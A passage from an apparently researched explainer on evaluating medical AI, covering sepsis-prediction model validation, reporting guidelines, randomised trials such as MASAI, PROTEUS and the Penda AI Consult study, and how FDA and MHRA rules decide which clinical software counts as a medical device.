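| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

All three rows use the same scores and patients, so a maker could correctly quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85.

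Even the AUC of 0.89 was high largely because many cases were easy. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and only 0.3% of those people had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis, the AUC was 0.75. A warning would be most useful for these patients, since the doctors already know they are ill but not which of them will get worse.

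At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged 21.2% of all encounters, and staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The researchers derived this threshold from the trial's own data, but with 5,832 sepsis cases, chance probably had little effect on the results.

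Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was relying on clinicians' suspicions. Ignoring predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but ignoring those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. They conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems generous given the lactate result.

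A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the alerts. Staff might treat patients sooner, learn to ignore the alerts, or give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. Epic built the first version on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the record to produce a risk score. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

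*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
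| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but that was one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

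According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have found the 183 patients. The point about thresholds answers only half of the criticism, because a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but raise the share of missed cases above 67%. The AUC of 0.63 also already takes every threshold into account.

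Later studies of the first version were mostly unfavourable. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window in two Houston emergency departments. Over the whole stay, it caught 41.5%, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reported that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

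The first version of the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.87 when researchers counted predictions from the entire hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A hospital that saw only the higher figure would have had good reason to buy the model.

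Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson said this definition had not existed when the company developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, so Epic must have developed the first model at least two years before releasing it.

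The new version is better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 encounters. Depending on the health system, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This time the outside results roughly matched Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86. At 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

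But staff were seeing the new version's alerts, so this was not a silent trial of that version. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert could help create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on having alerts.

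The Tufts study did run version 2 silently, but it raises a different problem. The model produces 96 scores a day for each patient, and most studies reduce them to one per stay. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one.

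They then tested how well the score at each hour of each stay predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient method gives a higher AUC partly because it ignores false alerts that came long before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for false alerts. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

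Tufts used the general version of the model, without local training, which may have lowered both figures. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 when they scored individual predictions from their locally trained version. The per-patient figure is still useful to a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, but a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the hourly figure.

Many hospitals have not moved to the better version. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's predictors found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic answered that most of the studies in the analysis had tested its first-generation models. That is true, but the result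 still matters for patients at hospitals that use those models.

Epic also argues that accuracy is the wrong test if patients do better. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company's claim that the first version reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44% at one organisation and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner at another. Dutta and colleagues doubt the mortality result because the study behind it compared periods before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff look harder for sepsis, they find milder cases, and the death rate among recorded cases falls even if no more patients survive.

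The evidence on antibiotics is stronger. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients. Doctors saw the alerts for 285 patients, and the software silenced them for the other 313.

A more recent before-and-after study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), found that 1.21% of inpatients died after clinicians began to see the scores, compared with the 1.82% expected from earlier patients' records. But the study covered only four months with visible scores, and other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the lower death rate.

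### Reporting a study fully and doing it well

Readers can check for these problems only if researchers describe what they did. Several groups of methodologists have written checklists of what to report, and separate tools for judging whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results.

| Tool | Purpose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting an accuracy study of an AI test | The test and reference standard, their timing, the flow of patients, the data sets, fairness |
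| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting how researchers built or tested a prediction model | Data, predictors, outcome, sample size, missing values, performance |
| QUADAS-2 (2011) | Judging bias in an accuracy study | Choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, flow and timing |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging bias in a study of a prediction model | Participants, predictors, outcome, analysis |

STARD-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of AI diagnostic accuracy, adds 18 new or modified items to a general checklist from 2015. Its developers argued in *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021) that, without rules specific to AI, doctors and buyers were poorly placed to judge such studies or compare their results. According to *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity,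 Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022), guidelines seem to make papers more complete, especially when researchers know about them.

A complete report can still describe a weak study. Researchers who choose their threshold after seeing the results and drop every blurred film can satisfy STARD-AI, a reporting guideline, by disclosing both choices, but a reviewer using QUADAS-2 to assess risk of bias should mark the study as biased. If a well-run study is poorly reported, nobody outside the team can tell that it was well run. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a consensus paper on a new screening test, therefore recommends using reporting guidelines and bias-assessment tools together.

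Wong and colleagues followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, and their paper gives the share of sepsis cases excluded at each health system. A hospital considering the model can use that share to work out that a sensitivity of 60% may mean 42% in practice. Following the guideline did not remove the effect of live alerts on the results or add back the patients excluded because they had no blood count.

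## What do trials in live care show that accuracy studies cannot?

An accuracy study measures only how often the tool's answers are correct. In a live trial, clinicians receive those answers while caring for patients, so researchers can observe how clinicians use them and what happens to the patients. Few authorised devices have been tested in such trials, and the results have been mixed.

### From a correct answer to a better outcome

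A correct answer helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it, and if treatment then works. Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 patients whose illness the doctors would have missed. The doctors notice 90% of the flags, believe 70% of those, and change the care of 80% of the patients whose flags they believe. Treatment helps 30% of these patients. The number who benefit is

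$$100 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \approx 15$$

A more sensitive tool that flagged 110 patients would help one or two more. Persuading the doctors to believe 90% of the flags would help about four more, but they would probably believe more of the false alarms too.

The last step, treatment, can fail even when everyone does their job. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, point out that randomised trials showed screening for breast and prostate cancer to be less worthwhile than doctors had expected. They give the example of software that looks for polyps during a colonoscopy, where finding as many as possible is not necessarily best because some polyps grow too slowly to do harm in a patient's lifetime.

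More diagnoses do not by themselves show that patients benefit. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled three randomised trials, with 31,983 patients, of AI used to detect weak pumping of the heart from a routine heart tracing. Doctors with the tool made 35% more new diagnoses (95% confidence interval 14% to 60%), while referrals for heart ultrasound hardly changed. This suggests that they chose better whom to scan, but it does not show that patients lived longer. The review rates the certainty of the finding as high in the text but low in a table.

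### When clinicians ignore the tool or trust it too much

Clinicians leave a lot of good advice from AI tools unused. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Penda Health, a private clinic network in and around Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes of clinical officers, who see patients after a three-year diploma, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Family physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

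A model's bad advice can also end up in the patient's final record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from the same network in 2024. The model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. However, in 118 visits, the clinician's initial notes contained a risk that was gone by the final version.

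Training in AI does not seem to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% chose to do, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the average loss on those cases was 28 points. The trial shows how vulnerable doctors are to an AI error, but not how much harm a good tool does overall, because a tool that was wrong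 half the time would be unusually bad.

A tool can raise physicians' average accuracy and still lead some of them to abandon correct answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

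Whether physicians kept a correct answer when the model was wrong depended largely on its citations. If none of the sources seemed to support the model, 23 of 25 kept their answer, but only 8 of 23 kept it when a source did seem to support the model. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support for the model in a source. There was also no group that took a second look without the model, and a second look alone might have fixed some of the errors. Still, the usual advice to make language models cite their sources may not be enough to protect patients from a wrong answer.

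### Starting small

Before a large trial, it makes sense to let a few clinicians use the tool under close supervision. Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for these early live studies, describe who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, how often clinicians followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and what the team changed during the study. Such a study is too small to show a benefit to patients, but it can expose a confusing screen or a badly timed alert while few people are at risk.

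A pilot in live care can also show that clinicians stop using a tool. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) piloted SHAKED, which combines several language models, in a hospital emergency department for four weeks. It found that the tool could be introduced safely, but that clinicians used it less and less over that time. If most clinicians abandon a tool within the first month, a two-year randomised trial of it would measure very little of its effect on care.

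### Whom to randomise

Random assignment makes the groups alike except for the tool, apart from chance differences. Researchers can assign patients, clinicians or whole sites.

Assigning patients one by one gives the most information per patient. The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden did this with 105,934 women, as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *PROTEUS* did the same with 2,341 patients at 20 UK centres to test AI in stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test of the heart at rest and under stress. But the same clinician may see patients from both groups. Anything the clinician learns from the tool will then help the comparison group too, which will shrink the measured difference.

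Agweyu and colleagues assigned clinicians for this reason. AI Consult was on for 52 clinical officers and off for 51. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per clinician and $\rho$ measures how similar results are among patients of the same clinician. The researchers planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a $\rho$ of only 0.006. Even with a $\rho$ this small, 9,000 patients would provide about as much information as 6,000 assigned individually.

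Colleagues in the same clinic can still share ideas across trial groups, and at Penda a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Assigning whole clinics or hospitals to each group addresses the sharing of ideas, but it leaves far fewer units to compare.

Studies that use written cases can test the same doctor with and without AI. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a study in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two with ordinary references but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The third condition is useful because many doctors already use chatbots, so a group without AI may no longer represent normal practice.

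### Accuracy, process or patient outcomes

Researchers also have to choose the endpoint, the result that decides whether the tool has succeeded. It can be an accuracy measure, a process measure such as the quality of a treatment plan, or a patient outcome. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that deaths matter more than measures the tool affects directly, but a change in deaths is harder to attribute to the tool because deaths have many other causes.

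He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), in *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, used a measure closely tied to the tool they tested, an AI that estimates ejection fraction (the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat). Normally a sonographer traces the chamber on the ultrasound and a cardiologist corrects the result. The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 scans to a first tracing by AI or by a sonographer. They did not tell the cardiologists which had made the tracing, because a cardiologist who distrusts AI might change more of its figures.

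The cardiologists changed the figure by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8% of the AI scans and 27.2% of the sonographer scans. With AI, they took a median of 54 seconds instead of 64, and the sonographers no longer had to spend two minutes tracing.

A cardiologist who leaves an initial figure unchanged may agree with it or may be anchored by it. The final figures differed from the first tracings by an average of 2.8 points with AI and 3.8 with sonographers. They differed much more, by 6.3 and 7.2 points, from the figures a cardiologist had reported when the patient was originally scanned. Bryan He and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring. The AI group's final figures were still closer to those original reports, which the tracings could not have influenced, and that makes the result more convincing. However, the trial used stored scans from a single hospital, and no patient's treatment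 depended on the readings. The AI also had almost no advantage on poor-quality images.

MASAI used an endpoint much more directly tied to patients' health. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the software marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that earlier results had shown 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. If the AI finds dangerous tumours earlier, this rate should be lower.

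There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity gives some reassurance about overdiagnosis because it came from invasive cancers and not from in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless.

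ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and credits the AI with a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The saving in radiologists' time is much better established than any reduction in interval cancers, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

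### Showing that a tool is no worse

MASAI succeeded because its aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that screening with AI was not worse than normal screening by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20%. In absolute terms, the researchers would accept up to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women in exchange for less reading work. That is a value judgement, so researchers have to make it before they see the data.

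The test looks at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval and not at the central estimate:

| Trial | Measure | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Interval cancers with AI, divided by those without | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Upper end below 1.20 | Yes |
| PROTEUS | AUC with AI, minus AUC without | 0.09 (−0.22 to 0.39) | Lower end above −0.05 | No |

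Both central estimates favour the AI. MASAI passed narrowly, while PROTEUS failed because its interval was so wide that it included a serious loss of accuracy. The public registration, ISRCTN's *PROTEUS*, already gave the margin of 0.05, so the researchers could not have changed it afterwards unnoticed.

### Why strong accuracy did not carry over in PROTEUS

The software in PROTEUS, EchoGo Pro, estimates from a stress echocardiogram how likely a patient is to have severe coronary disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Echocardiography* cites good results from before PROTEUS: a sensitivity of 84.4% and a specificity of 92.7% on 154 scans, and an AUC of 0.93 for clinicians who used the software as an assistant.

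In the trial, clinicians had to decide whom to send for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. A referral counted as correct if the patient had severe disease that needed a procedure to restore blood flow. A patient whom they did not refer counted as missed if he or she had a heart attack or similar acute event within six months. ESC (2024), the European Society of Cardiology, gives the counts for each group:

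| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 27 | 34 |
| Other referrals | 9 | 15 |
| Missed patients | 22 | 19 |
| Sensitivity | 27/49 = 55.1% | 34/53 = 64.2% |

Only 102 of the 2,213 patients with complete follow-up count towards sensitivity, so the interval had to be wide. The AUCs, 0.63 with AI and 0.55 without, look close to chance but are hard to interpret. For a single yes-or-no decision, the AUC normally equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here would be about 0.81 with AI and 0.77 without. The reported AUCs seem to come from a different calculation. The result would probably still have missed the margin with the usual formula.

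In *PROTEUS*, Upton blames the low number of referrals. Upton led the trial and also founded and runs Ultromics, which makes the software. The researchers had planned for about 15% of patients to go on to angiography, as in EVAREST, an earlier study of UK practice, but put the actual rate at about 8%. Even 8% seems too high, since the 85 referrals in the table are under 4% of the patients.

One likely reason is that large trials had meanwhile found drug treatment to be as good as a procedure for many patients. *Changes in coronary disease management decisions in real-world practice*, which uses EVAREST data, found that doctors in the later period sent fewer patients for angiography after a positive stress echocardiogram. The drop was mainly among patients with moderately reduced blood flow, and it meant that a correct reading was less likely to change a patient's care.

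The interval was wide because too few patients were referred, but the trial was also a harder test than the earlier study, which checked the software against disease confirmed by angiography. In PROTEUS, only referred patients had an angiogram. Not referring someone with severe but silent disease counted as a correct decision, while a sudden blockage after a normal scan counted as a miss, though perhaps no reader could have avoided it. The clinicians also had symptoms, history and drug treatment to consider, while the software had only images. The trial therefore failed to show that the software's earlier accuracy leads to decisions at least as good as those doctors already make, but it did not show that the earlier accuracy figures were wrong.

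The researchers see more promise in centres that perform few of these tests. Medicom reports that the AUC there was 0.58 with AI and 0.33 without, a difference of 0.25 (interval −0.02 to 0.62). Upton's explanation is that clinicians who read fewer scans have less chance to keep up their skills, and in an earlier reader study the weakest readers gained most. This is plausible, but the interval includes no difference, and an AUC of 0.33, which is worse than chance, suggests that the comparison is based on very few patients. Upton describes the subgroup results as hypotheses for further trials, which seems right. The remark in ESC's announcement that AI could bring all operators "up to the same level of accuracy" goes well beyond these results.

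### Better notes without better outcomes

The Penda trial measured both the process of care and patient outcomes, and the results for the two differed. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Patients did not know which group they were in.

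| Endpoint | Adjusted odds ratio, AI against no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the first row as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. In the raw figures, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. The odds ratio favours the tool only after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, so the 23% does not mean that about a quarter of the observed failures disappeared. The adjustment is legitimate. One clinic, for instance, contributed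 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, so a high failure rate there would have made the tool look worse than it was.

The trial may simply have been too small. To detect a fall in a failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

patients, before any allowance for clustering. The researchers planned to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 per group. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

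Fourteen days may also be too short to see the harm from a missed diagnosis. A Penda clinical officer described a baby who seemed to have a cold, but whose raised heart rate triggered an alert. Listening to the heart revealed a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If the officer had sent the baby home, the defect might not have caused visible problems for months.

The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so the physicians grading the notes were sometimes grading the model's text. Antibiotic use, malaria prescribing, and the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not change detectably. The Nigerian study of GPT-4 also fits this explanation, because doctors who only read the notes saw a larger improvement than those who had examined the patients. However, spending on antibiotics at Penda fell by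 about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They found no harm they could attribute to the tool, but the trial had only six deaths, too few to rule out a rare harm. It also tested only one version of one model, in a network that already audits its clinicians' work, and newer models might do better.

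### What a protocol and a report should contain

Software in a trial needs more description than a drug and its dose, because its behaviour depends on the version, the data it receives and the person using it. Two guidelines from 2020 add these details to the standard checklists for trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which researchers write beforehand, and CONSORT-AI covers the final report.

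They ask researchers to state the tool's intended use and exact version, how staff collected and selected the input data, and what happened when data were missing or of poor quality. They also ask what skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, how the team looked for errors and what it found, and whether others can obtain the software or its code.

The answers determine how widely a trial's result applies. The paper by He and colleagues reports that 274 scans were excluded because they were too poor to trace, so a hospital with many poor scans should expect less from the tool than the trial found. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and its settings, and have published the full instructions they gave it, so a clinic that installs a different model under the same product name can tell that the trial did not test it.

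### Which tools need an outcome trial?

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI is repeating a mistake that medicine began to correct in the 1990s, when researchers realised that a treatment could improve a laboratory value without helping the patient. A systematic review by Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 789 of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models nominally concerned treatment. Kaul and Khurshid found that 702 of those 789 judged the models' answers against guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment decisions based on what happened to real patients.

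Their main demand is that developers train and test models on real outcomes, for example by having the models predict the results of past randomised trials. They do not ask for a new trial of every tool. They accept that diagnosis and other intermediate tasks are worth pursuing, but want at least a rough estimate of how much doing better on those tasks improves treatment outcomes. They say this estimate should come from researchers who study clinical evaluation and deployment, not the algorithms' developers.

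For a measurement aid, much of that estimate already exists. Doctors consider an implantable defibrillator when a patient's ejection fraction is 35% or lower, and earlier treatment trials used such thresholds to select patients. If AI produces the same measurement with less scatter, the evidence for the treatment still applies. In the trial by He and colleagues, the first and final measurements fell on opposite sides of the 35% threshold in 1.3% of scans first measured by AI and 3.1% of those first measured by sonographers.

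A trial to measure how that difference affects patient outcomes would need too many patients to be feasible. On the pessimistic assumption that each of those extra 18 crossings per 1,000 scans led to a wrong decision about a defibrillator, and that each wrong decision raised the patient's risk of death by 7 percentage points, there would be 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If about 20% of patients would die during the study anyway, the trial would need more than 1.5 million patients per group by the formula above. Requiring such a trial would keep a useful tool out of clinics without producing an answer.

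The exemption has limits. The tool has to measure the same thing on the hospital's own equipment, and Tupu, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, warn that models can lose accuracy on other manufacturers' scanners. Cardiologists also have to remain able to spot a wrong figure, and the anchoring in He's trial raises some doubt about whether they can. The tool must also not change who counts as ill. Software that finds smaller tumours or milder heart disease brings in patients whom the old treatment trials never studied, so those trials' results may not apply to them. A general adviser such as AI Consult is even further from qualifying, because it comments on every kind of illness and there is no established measurement to check it against.

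## Which AI tools need a regulator's approval at all?

A device regulator can demand evidence only for products that are legally medical devices. Some software that affects diagnoses falls outside that definition, because the definition depends on the purpose the maker states for a product, not on its technology. Even a medical device may not need anyone's approval before sale. In Britain, for instance, makers of the lowest-risk devices classify the products themselves.

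### The maker's stated purpose

US, British and EU law all define a medical device by its intended purposes, which include diagnosing, preventing and treating disease. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes two imaginary AI scribes that work identically. Both listen to a consultation and write a summary for the doctor to check. The first is not a device because its maker says only that it saves paperwork, while the second is a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

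The MHRA judges a product's purpose from its label, instructions and all promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not count if the maker implies the opposite elsewhere. Software is not a medical device just because a hospital uses it. A digital textbook may help a doctor reach a diagnosis, but it is not a device because it only reproduces a text.

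A rule based on technology would work poorly for language models, since the same model can draft a letter or suggest a diagnosis. But a rule based on purpose gives makers a reason to be careful about how they describe their products. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) reports that some makers deliberately stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction by avoiding explicit medical claims or presenting their products as wellness tools.

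### The US exemption for decision support

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the US definition of a device. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the Act's criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation of them. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Unlike the Act, the guidance does not bind makers or the FDA.

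Under the first criterion, exempt software may not analyse a medical image, a signal from a sensor or laboratory instrument, or a pattern, which the FDA takes to mean repeated measurements. A single blood glucose result is not a pattern, but readings from a continuous monitor every 30 minutes are. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. In its examples, it treats hourly oxygen readings as a pattern, but not routine vital signs taken at separate visits.

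Under the second criterion, the software must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan does not. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance. A heart-risk calculator that adds genetic variants with no established relevance would remain a device.

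The third criterion requires the software to support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Software that lists possible diagnoses meets this criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives a single specific diagnosis does not. Software that advises patients or their carers also fails, because they are not health professionals.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives a single answer. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change this policy without a change in the law.

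Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers identify the inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and tell the user about missing data. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It fails this criterion because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the training patients resembled the doctor's own, or which variables mattered most.

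Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth criterion, since the user is unlikely to have time to check it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives the example of a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This tool qualifies for the leniency on single answers, but it would not if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

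This criterion assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

### An image reader and a text-based adviser

Consider software that finds and assesses lung nodules on chest X-rays, and a language model that reads a doctor's typed notes and suggests diagnoses:

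| Criterion | Image reader | Text-based adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Passes if the notes contain only separate readings |
| 2. Works from medical information | Fails | Passes if its inputs and sources are accepted ones |
| 3. Supports a professional's judgement | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Passes with a list; a single diagnosis fails, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
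| 4. The professional can check the basis | Cannot rescue it | Passes only if the decision is not urgent and the maker explains enough |

An AI tool that reads medical images is a device, however carefully a radiologist checks its work. It would still be a device if it gave a ranked list of possibilities, because its input would still be an image. But software that takes the radiologist's written findings and drafts a report with a suggested diagnosis can qualify for more lenient treatment by the FDA.

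The text-based adviser may be exempt, but a small change, such as analysing a heart tracing, offering a version for patients or adding an alarm, could make it a device. The FDA counts software as a device if it analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a professional. The Epic Sepsis Model seems to fit that description.

In Britain, the adviser would probably count as a medical device from the start. The MHRA gives the example of a product that analyses a doctor's dictation and a patient's test results, then suggests diagnoses for the doctor to review. It treats this product as a device, partly because the doctor sees little or none of the reasoning behind the suggestions. Software that only supplies reference information may not count as a device, but software that suggests what is wrong with a particular patient does more than supply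 information.

### How wide should the exemption be?

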